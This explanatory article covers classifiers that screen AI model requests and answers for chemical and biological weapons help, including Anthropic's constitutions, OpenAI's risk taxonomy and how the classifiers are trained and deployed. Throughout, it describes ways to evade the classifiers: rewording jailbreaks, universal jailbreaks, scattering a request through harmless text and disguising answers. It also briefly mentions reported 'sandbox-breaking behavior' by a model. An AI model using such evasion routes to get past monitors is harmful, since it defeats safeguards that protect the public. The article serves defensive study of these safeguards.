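# Classifiers that detect biological and chemical weapons misuse in AI models

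## What these classifiers are and what they are meant to stop

Companies that offer large AI models to the public also run smaller programs, called classifiers, that score requests and answers for particular kinds of danger and can block those that score too high. Some classifiers check whether a request seeks, or an answer gives, help with biological or chemical weapons, two of the four kinds covered by CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Much of the public information about these classifiers comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind have similar safeguards.

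Biology and chemistry are hard to filter because so much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told the Financial Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine (the article also ran in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

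### Two requests to one guarded model

A student might ask a chatbot how an mRNA vaccine gets human cells to make a viral protein, while another user asks the same chatbot for instructions for producing a nerve agent.

The student's question goes first to a classifier that reads requests. It gets a low score, well under the threshold, which is the score above which the classifier acts. The main model starts to answer, a second classifier scores the text as it appears, and that score stays low too. The student gets the explanation and has no reason to suspect that any checking took place. (Some systems have a different layout, with one classifier reading the request and the answer together.)

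The nerve-agent request scores high and the first classifier blocks it. Without the classifier, the main model would probably have declined anyway, because developers train their models to turn down such requests. This learned tendency, called trained refusal, is often enough to stop a plainly worded request, but a person may reword the request until the model answers it. A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards in this way is called a jailbreak. A disguised request may also get past the first classifier, but the second one scores what the model writes and can cut the answer off partway through. A blocked request may still get an answer from another model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic introduced a fallback for the Fable models, its most capable public line, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request.

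A trained refusal is one of thousands of behaviors the main model has learned, and it competes with the model's tendency to be helpful. A misuse classifier is separate from the main model and has a single job. The developer generates its training data from a written list of allowed and disallowed content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the example of a list that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer can change the list and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

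To measure how much classifiers add to trained refusals, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with and without classifiers. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and the model with classifiers blocked more than 95%. The prompts included many of the most effective jailbreaks then known, so the 14% doesn't measure how often Claude refused people who simply asked. Anthropic also wrote both the attacks and the defence, which is a reason to want other tests as well. Still, the gap is very large, and it explains why developers stopped relying on refusals alone.

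### Counting hits and false alarms

A classifier produces a score, and a person has to choose the threshold. Three rates describe the effects of that choice. The counts below are invented and assume that a classifier has screened 10,000 requests, 100 of which were harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
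| All requests | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags (95 out of 100, or 95%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful (95 out of 194, or about 49%).

This classifier catches nearly all harmful requests and rarely flags harmless ones, yet about half of its alarms are false because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Weapons requests presumably make up much less than 1% of real traffic, so an even larger share of alarms would be false there.

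Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more harmful requests through. Suppose a higher threshold flags 80 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 80% and the false-positive rate drops to about 0.2%, but 20 harmful requests now get through instead of 5. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm comes from missing a harmful request and how much comes from blocking a scientist. Calculating all three rates also requires sorting the requests correctly into harmful and harmless, and reasonable people will disagree about some dual-use requests.

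### The non-expert with many questions

The harm from a missed request depends on who is asking. The designers of the first classifiers had in mind someone who wants to cause harm but lacks the training to do it. They worried about uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what textbooks, search engines and other sources already give. Several specialists who spoke to the Financial Times brought up Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They fear that AI tools could make that kind of attack easier for another such group.

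*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Anthropic's system, argues that a model would have to meet three conditions to give a non-expert significant uplift. It would have to be reliable, since a non-expert usually can't check a scientific claim. It would have to help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up, because making a weapon is a long process with many steps. And its answers would have to be detailed, correct and specific, well beyond general knowledge.

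Some evidence supports the reliability condition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model) describes how specialists and non-specialists tried to plan attacks using a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yield and dose that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch the errors, while those who didn't carried them into their plans.

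Based on these conditions, Sharma and colleagues aim to stop the universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that reliably gets highly detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. Anyone who has one effectively has a model without safeguards. On this view, a method that works on one question but fails on the next is much less worrying.

In a simplified example, a project needs good answers to twenty questions, and a jailbreak works on each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of getting all twenty is *p*²⁰, which is about 82% when *p* is 0.99, about 12% when *p* is 0.9, and roughly one in a million when *p* is 0.5. A defence that stops only half of the answers would therefore look poor in a test of single questions but could still make the project fail.

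The calculation makes the defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers can try again. But trying again is hard for a non-expert. When Anthropic held a public contest to break its classifiers in 2025, participants had an automated grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have no grader and would have to test an answer by following it. Repeated attempts also keep setting off the classifiers, and a company can look for accounts that do this.

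Developers who reason this way accept that the model will sometimes give a harmful answer. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran, participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and extracted some harmful information. The team still counted the defence as having held, because nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. In a May 2025 policy revision, Anthropic gave another reason for focusing on universal jailbreaks. It was concerned about large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft of the model.

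This argument is weaker when the person asking is an expert. A trained virologist might need help with two questions rather than twenty, and at *p* = 0.5 the chance of getting both answers is one in four. A leaked answer matters a good deal in that case, and finding "no universal jailbreak" is much less reassuring. Anthropic has taken a step towards addressing this concern. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set a goal in February 2026 of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined, because it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can imitate. It marked the goal complete in October.

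### The policies behind the classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. Early versions matched levels of model capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. They also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the outside research group GovAI. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy describes the plan for the third level, ASL-3, which had four layers: real-time classifiers on requests and answers, access controls for different groups of users, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks quickly.

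Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. As gentic.news later noted, the company was still unsure whether the model had reached the capability level that required them. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat.

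Anthropic now uses two capability levels for these weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use existing chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a weapon that might cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

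In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This narrowed the promise to pause. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to delay in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead and can't yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In other situations, it may pause but doesn't have to.

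The July rewrite kept the classifiers. For CB-1 models, Anthropic is to maintain guards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with exemptions for trusted users and continued bounties. This is a rather loose minimum, since it compares new classifiers with an older system and doesn't specify a rate they have to reach. For CB-2 models, the company plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

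Anthropic has already widened the range of biology it restricts without declaring that a model has reached CB-2. In the September 2026 system card, it concludes that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Anthropic restricts dual-use research biology anyway because the model is so capable, and it kept this arrangement for the versions that followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms: Fable, with strong biology safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos, for organisations that pass a vetting programme. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and that an older model, Opus 5, answers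 them instead.

A written policy doesn't guarantee that the classifiers are running. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its exchanges with contractors had gone without the bioweapon classifiers for eleven months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in 2026 that it trains its models to handle dual-use biology requests safely, monitors continuously for signs of abuse, and works with government and biosecurity experts. Like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it vets users who want access to advanced capabilities.

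It is hard to tell whether a model has reached one of these levels. Anthropic writes in the summary of its September card that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but writes in the body that this is difficult to say with full confidence and that it is treating the model conservatively. The test results suggest that the model has reached CB-1 but don't prove it. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while experts had averaged 0.221. But when specialists rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert), the biologists' median was 2, and one of the three chemists gave it 0.

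In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision in November that its newest model also stays below CB-2. But thezvi complained that such decisions ultimately depend on "vibes" and asked what score would have changed the answer. Part of the difficulty is that the risk is hard to test. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank Rand, told the Financial Times that nobody can test it from end to end, because that would mean having someone actually build a bioweapon.

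## Deciding what counts as weapons-relevant and building the training data

To train a classifier that blocks help with catastrophic weapons, a company needs a very large number of requests and answers, each labeled as harmful or harmless. It can't rely only on examples from its users, because genuine requests for weapons help are presumably rare and past requests won't cover all the ways someone might ask in the future.

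Anthropic has a language model write the training examples from a list of rules. OpenAI has published less about its training data, but it has described how it worked with outside specialists to sort biology into risk categories, and how biologists labelled the hardest examples in its tests.

### From a list of rules to a training set

The list of allowed and disallowed content, called a constitution, consists of short descriptions in plain English. Sharma and colleagues start by giving it to a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write the harmful examples. The model writes requests that span the categories on the list, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each. The classifier that checks answers doesn't receive the requests, but it trains on harmful and harmless answers about the same subject, so it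 can't rely on the topic alone to tell them apart.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic. If polite refusals stayed among the answers labeled harmful, the classifier would learn to treat them as harmful, so another language model finds and removes them.

Next, the team expands the dataset by translating the examples, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also varies the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a model before the user's first message, and combines these changes. The changes are supposed to preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps the original's label. If the team starts with 1,000 examples and makes versions in five languages, with four phrasings in each, it ends up with 20,000. One mislabelled original would then produce 20 mislabelled examples. Still, classifiers generally did better with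 more data and more kinds of transformation.

The team can also have a model invent attacks, a technique called automated red teaming. They give a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and a forbidden request from the synthetic data, and instruct it to find a new way to get the request answered. For long conversations, the model writes an outline first and then fills in the turns. Other models check whether the attack produced anything harmful.

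Many attacks that passed the check had failed to get an answer to the original question. Training on those attacks made the classifiers worse at catching jailbreaks, and training on every attack that passed made the classifiers block too many harmless prompts. The team then kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answers to the same questions asked directly. It also added a nearly equal number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as what sarin is and whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and innocent questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

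The generated attacks helped the classifiers Anthropic tested in its first bounty. The team left them out for the later chemical-weapons classifiers. Early experiments had shown that the innocent questions were too similar to the harmful categories and made the data noisier. This result is awkward because borderline questions are the ones a deployed classifier most needs to get right.

Finally, the training data includes ordinary, harmless queries to keep the classifier from flagging harmless text as dangerous. Sharma and colleagues got these queries from a contractor and didn't use conversations from Claude's users.

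The classifiers learn to flag text that is too garbled to understand and any attempt to teach the model a cipher or an invented language, even if the hidden content has nothing to do with chemistry or biology. They do this because a classifier can't assess an answer it can't decode. But the rule also catches people who make up a code for a puzzle or a game.

### The chemical-weapons constitution

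Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they used for chemical weapons. The half that covers harmful content relies on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1997. An annex to the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and the mustard agents. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Many of these are precursors, the ingredients for making a weapon.

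The constitution disallows conversations about acquiring Schedule 1 chemicals, producing them, formulating them (turning a raw chemical into a usable preparation) or using them as weapons. A separate entry disallows help with evading controls such as export rules and suppliers' checks on their customers. That entry also covers Schedule 2 chemicals, presumably because they include precursors that an attacker would have to buy.

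For most of these entries, a conversation should set off the classifier only if it combines a listed chemical with a listed activity. A history student who asks which countries have used sarin should not set it off, because the question involves none of the listed activities. Nor should a distiller who asks how to purify a spirit, since purification is a listed activity but the question names no scheduled chemical.

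The harmless half is much longer and has three parts. The table gives a few entries from each, with the harmful half for comparison.

| Part of the constitution | Some of its entries | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering Schedule 1 chemicals; getting round controls on Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals | Harmful |
| Other chemistry | Common medicines, cooking, fireworks, laboratory safety, very basic or vague information about chemical weapons | Harmless |
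| Crimes outside chemistry | Building a gun, phishing, insider trading | Harmless |
| Everything else | Gardening advice, string theory, making a sandwich | Harmless |

The classifier treats building a gun as harmless because the main model's trained refusals are there to deal with guns and phishing. If the classifier reacted to every kind of wrongdoing, the company could no longer learn anything specific about chemical weapons from its alarms.

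Some of the stranger entries under "everything else" repeat words from the harmful half. They include purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. Sharma and colleagues don't explain them, but the entries seem meant to stop the classifier from reacting to words like "purify" and "release" on their own.

The team also found that a classifier's performance depends on how the model it starts from was trained. They compared three versions of the same small Claude model. The first had only been pretrained on a large amount of text. The second had also been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the third had that same training followed by further training to be helpful only. The version with only pretraining made the best classifier. According to the paper, the likely reason is that a model with safety training may have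 learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only explosives related to chemical weapons.

The treaty doesn't settle every case, even in chemistry. The constitution allows "very basic or vague" information about chemical weapons and prohibits information about producing them, but it has no rule for how much detail makes an answer prohibited. It also lists information on how to get access to chemical laboratories as harmful, and getting access to a college laboratory as harmless. The classifier learns from the examples a model writes for each category, so in practice those examples determine the boundary.

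### What the harmless list adds

The harmless list makes classifiers more convenient for users, and Sharma and colleagues found that it also helps catch attacks. They trained one set of classifiers with examples generated from the list and another without them, using the fixed pool of ordinary text for both. Including the generated examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%.

The paper's explanation has to do with thresholds. The team chooses a threshold that catches as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit. Imagine a classifier that gives chemistry homework a score of 0.7. To leave homework alone, the team has to put the threshold above 0.7, and a disguised attack that scores 0.6 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry brings homework down to 0.2, the threshold can drop to 0.3 and the classifier stops the same attack. (These scores are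 invented.)

The team also removed one part of the harmless list at a time. Each removal, even of the examples about phishing and gardening, made the classifiers worse, especially the one that reads answers. No single part mattered most for both classifiers. Early experiments also suggested a way to keep improving the list. When the team found subjects that a classifier blocked by mistake, added them as harmless categories and retrained, false positives fell.

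These results come from one company's tests with one constitution, and Sharma and colleagues say only that their explanation is "likely". But the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss. Outsiders therefore can't judge a classifier by reading only the list of what it blocks, because much of its accuracy depends on the list of what it allows.

### OpenAI's biology categories

OpenAI first worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, some from the research organisation SecureBio, to describe how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. They identified dozens of tactics and techniques. OpenAI then picked out the critical steps, which are those where an attacker who failed would have to give up or would lose a lot of time, that different kinds of attacker would all need, and where AI would be central to success.

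The company used this work to write a taxonomy, or set of categories, for biological content. Its system card for ChatGPT agent, from July 2025, describes the three most important categories:

- Biological weaponization is help with processes that belong to real weapons work and are unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
- High-risk dual-use biology is any help that gives meaningful uplift in designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent.
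- Low-risk dual-use biology is general explanation that wouldn't directly enable someone to do laboratory work or get hold of materials.

OpenAI uses the taxonomy in several safeguards. It trained the main model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics. A separate monitoring model sorts answers into the same categories to determine whether the user may see them. The company also uses the categories to find accounts that its staff should review. Sharing one taxonomy keeps the safeguards consistent, but all of them could miss something the taxonomy leaves out.

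When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI repeated the taxonomy word for word. It also reused the monitoring models from ChatGPT agent and didn't test them again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main model has learned to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people who ask Astra the same biology question may therefore get different answers.

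### Why chemistry is easier to delimit than biology

Anthropic could build its chemical constitution on a list that governments had already agreed on. Biology has no equivalent list. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 instead bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. That test depends on purpose, which a classifier can't observe.

Governments keep lists of dangerous pathogens for export control and laboratory security. A classifier could use these lists, but the name of a pathogen is much weaker evidence of misuse than the name of a nerve agent. Thousands of scientists have good reason to grow dangerous viruses and bacteria so that they can diagnose, treat or prevent disease, while hardly anyone outside defence and a few specialised laboratories has a good reason to make sarin.

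Legitimate research and weapons work also involve some of the same activities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to use this overlap to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

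In OpenAI's taxonomy, high-risk dual-use biology covers growing and modifying agents for any purpose, which OpenAI acknowledges could include work on vaccines and medicines. Even a monitor that applied the category perfectly would block some useful science. Better training data can't fix that, because the problem is in the category's definition.

Filters also matter more for biological threats than for nuclear ones. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats than for nuclear and radiological ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. If a filter misses a nuclear question, the difficulty of getting uranium or plutonium still offers some protection. Biology has less of that protection, which is an argument for a wide filter, but it is also the field where a wide filter blocks the most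 legitimate work.

The chemical schedules have gaps of their own. Chlorine, a weapon in the First World War and now a common water treatment, isn't on any schedule. Phosgene, another weapon of that war, is on Schedule 3 because industry uses it in bulk, so it falls outside the published constitution. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after attackers had used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Governments knew that any list would have gaps, so the treaty also bans every other toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. That rule depends on intent, so conversations about unscheduled chemicals present the same difficulty as those about biology.

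The classifier may cover more than the schedules do, because the instruction that accompanies each conversation refers to widespread harm through chemical weapons in general and doesn't mention the treaty. How the classifier treats a question about chlorine would then depend on how far it generalises from its examples, which nobody can tell from the constitution.

Toxins such as ricin fall between the biological and chemical categories. They come from living things but don't replicate, so they don't fit OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual-use biology. But ricin is on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Anthropic's chemical constitution covers it.

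### Who labels the hard cases

Someone still has to decide how to categorise borderline answers. OpenAI used synthetic labels to test the classifier that separates biology from everything else, since a machine can usually tell whether a text is about biology. The monitoring model has a harder task, and OpenAI tested it on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and on examples at the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled each example by hand, and the labels were "cross calibrated", which presumably means that the experts compared their decisions and settled differences.

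These were test examples. OpenAI doesn't explain in that account who labelled the monitor's training data, if any of it was labelled. It also doesn't report how often the experts agreed before they conferred.

If two well-qualified biologists disagree about 15% of borderline cases, a monitor that matched one of them perfectly would look wrong to the other on 15% of those cases. Without an agreement rate, readers of the test results can't tell how many of a monitor's apparent mistakes are real and how many are cases on which specialists would disagree.

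Another test in the same system card suggests that a developer should have more than one expert review each hard case. OpenAI asked 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience to find errors planted in published protocols. The median scientist got 42% of the questions right, while the group's consensus answers got 54%. The comparison is loose because those questions had correct answers, whereas a label such as "high-risk dual use" also depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

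### Generated examples and expert labels compared

Both methods use experts. Three of Anthropic's staff advised Sharma and colleagues on the areas of harm, so specialist knowledge went into the method from the start. Unlike OpenAI's test, however, Anthropic's published method doesn't need an expert to read the individual examples.

Generated data is much faster to update. When Sharma and colleagues noticed weaknesses during development, they could adapt the classifiers without collecting new data by hand. This speed is probably the method's biggest advantage when the gap is narrow, such as a new style of jailbreak. Changing what the classifier should block takes longer, because people have to agree on the new rules. Anthropic spent several weeks on its August 2026 rewrite of a biology constitution. OpenAI may also be able to change its monitor quickly, since a reasoning model can follow revised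 written instructions. But biologists would still have to relabel the test cases that a new boundary affects.

A model can write examples for every category in dozens of languages, which no panel of biologists could do, but it covers only the categories someone thought to list. Experts who read real attacks can notice dangers that have no category yet. This is a good reason to include past failures in a test, as OpenAI did with the jailbreaks its earlier monitor had missed.

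The two methods also produce different kinds of errors. Experts make scattered mistakes and disagree with one another, but a second reader can catch some of these errors. A generated example is labeled by the heading it was written under. If the model's examples don't fit a heading's intended meaning, every example under that heading may be wrong in the same way, and the transformations then copy the error into every language. A classifier trained on this data would give consistent, high-confidence results, so its developer might not notice the error.

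The developer might not notice a gap in the training data, because the same kind of model that writes the training examples also helps to mark the test. Sharma and colleagues judged whether a jailbreak had worked by comparing the answer with answers from a helpful-only model. If that model lacks information about a particular route to a weapon, the route will be missing from both the training examples and the marking scheme. The classifier could then fail to detect content about that route and still get a good score.

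OpenAI guards against a related problem in its jailbreak tests of Astra. It trains and tests the main model with attacks written by AI models, and half of the test prompts come from an attacker model that it didn't use in training. This shows whether what the model learned applies to more than one attacker. The test can't reveal subjects that neither attacker model can write about, so developers still need experts in the field to identify them.

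Generating the data also requires a helpful-only model, which is itself dangerous if capable enough. OpenAI uses such models to test what its systems can do, and has security controls to reduce the risk of theft. A small developer or university group may not have a strong helpful-only model, or may not want to be responsible for protecting one. They can still train open guard models from constitutions, but the quality of their examples will be limited by the model that writes them.

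Developers can combine the methods, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 rewrite. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules before a model generated data from them. Experts could also check the generated examples. The filters Sharma and colleagues describe for their training data are themselves language models, so they may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the text. If a few biologists or chemists relabelled a random sample of several hundred examples without seeing the original labels, the developer could estimate how often the generated labels are wrong and how often the experts disagree with each other.

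## How the classifiers work inside a deployed model

Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a classifier that checks answers has to assess unfinished text. It also has to run on every conversation, though nearly all are harmless, and the company pays for that computing. The designs that Anthropic and OpenAI have used since 2025 differ mainly in what each classifier takes as input and how much of the traffic reaches the classifiers that are expensive to run.

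### Separate classifiers for requests and answers

Sharma and colleagues made both of their 2025 classifiers by fine-tuning language models, or training them further on a narrow task. They had first tried giving an ordinary model written instructions to act as a classifier. Fine-tuning let them fix weaknesses that testers found, and it can also make a classifier much cheaper to run.

The input classifier is a language model that receives the whole request inside a template describing the task. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the team trained this one to give its verdict as that token.

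The output classifier must score the answer after every token. It is a language model with a small added component that uses the model's internal state at each token to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer is cut off. The classifier stores its intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reread the answer each time a token arrives.

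Training a classifier means adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss. For the output classifier, the loss on an answer of *n* tokens is

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + BCE(*y*, *p*₁) + BCE(*y*, *p*₂) + … + BCE(*y*, *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the score after the first token, *p*₂ the score after the first two, and so on. The label *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln *p* for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. If the answer is harmful, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30. The next-token term, weighted by λ, rewards the classifier for continuing to predict ordinary text well, which makes it less likely to fit quirks in the labels.

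The simplest choice for *p* is the raw score at each token. But a deployed system can't take back a decision to stop, so one high score ends the answer even if the later scores would have been low. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. The table shows an invented five-token answer with a threshold of 0.6.

| Token | Raw score | Highest score so far | What happens in use |
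|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The answer continues |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | The answer continues |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | The system cuts the answer off |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | The user never gets this token |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | The user never gets this token |

Suppose the answer was harmless and the 0.70 was a mistake. The five BCE terms add up to about 1.9 with the raw scores and about 3.9 with the cumulative maximum, which counts the mistake again at tokens 4 and 5. The larger total better reflects the error's effect on the user, who lost the rest of the answer.

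Training on the cumulative maximum can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token passes on a correction. The team wanted to combine the stable start of the raw score with the maximum's closer match to the stopping rule, so they shifted gradually from the first to the second. They used (1 − ω) × raw score + ω × maximum, with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the fourth token in the table counts as 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.50.

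The stopping rule also works only if the surrounding software enforces it. During Anthropic's first bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The team traced the result to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype in that bounty used classifiers as large as the model they guarded. For the later chemical-weapons version, the team fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. The classifiers still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Even smaller classifiers would have saved money, but larger ones generally caught more attacks in the team's tests.

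### Reading the request and the answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, described two weaknesses of this design. An attacker could scatter the parts of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless text and have the model put them together, so that the input classifier did not detect the request. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the request.

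An output classifier that sees only the model's answer cannot always tell whether the answer is harmful, because its meaning can depend on the request. For example, "Add the second to the first and leave it overnight" could be a step in a bread recipe or in making a weapon, depending on what "the first" and "the second" refer to in the request. More training on answers would not fully solve this, because the classifier would still lack the request.

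Disguises of this kind also make the model worse at science, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may get wrong answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The team took the smaller drop as a sign that attackers could find other attacks that lowered accuracy even less.

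An exchange classifier reads the model's answer together with the user's request. It first scores the request alone. As the model writes, it scores the answer in batches of tokens, each time taking into account the whole conversation up to that point. It can store its processing of the request and reuse it for each batch.

The exchange classifier can also catch a request that looked harmless because it was split into scattered pieces. When the model puts the pieces together in its answer, the result often resembles a cipher, which the classifiers had already learned to block. The team didn't need a new training method because its standard input classifier also worked well when it was given answers as well as inputs.

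Paid attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query in the exchange classifier as in the older pair of classifiers. However, the exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute because it used a model the size of Haiku to read answers, where the older system used a small one. Cunningham and colleagues could have kept a separate output classifier as another layer, but they tested the simpler arrangement without it.

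### A cheaper classifier in front

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes money. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a small exchange classifier screens every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The small classifier can raise many false alarms without disrupting users, because each alarm only triggers a check by a second classifier, and only the second can block the conversation. The team could therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data.

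The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost of the cascade is

⅓ + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of those 0.43 units, or about 77%, as the paper reports. Even if the second stage used no compute, the total would fall only to 0.33. To save much more, the team had to replace the small classifier, which read everything.

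A cascade can miss attacks that its second stage would have caught alone, because the second stage only receives conversations that the first stage flags. If a hypothetical first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second stage flags 95% of those, the cascade would stop about 93% of attacks. Even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 98%. In Anthropic's tests with paid attackers, though, the cascade had almost the same rate of serious weaknesses per query as the exchange classifier, so the first stage doesn't seem to have let many extra attacks through.

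### Scoring the model's internal activations

While a model writes, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations at each of its layers. These numbers represent the text so far, and the model normally discards them after using them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations.

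Cunningham and colleagues give a rough comparison using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and that a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

The probe's score is a logit, a number that can take any value. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, 4 to about 98% and −4 to about 2%. Scores fluctuate from token to token, so during training the team averaged them over a window of 16 tokens to keep one odd word from triggering the classifier by itself. The deployed system instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because updating it requires storing only one number.

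Training the probe on unfinished answers was harder. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but harmful answers often begin harmlessly. The loss for the 2025 output classifier compares every score with the label of the complete answer. If two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety and one then turns to something dangerous, that paragraph is labelled harmful in one answer and harmless in the other. Training therefore pushes its score towards 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless.

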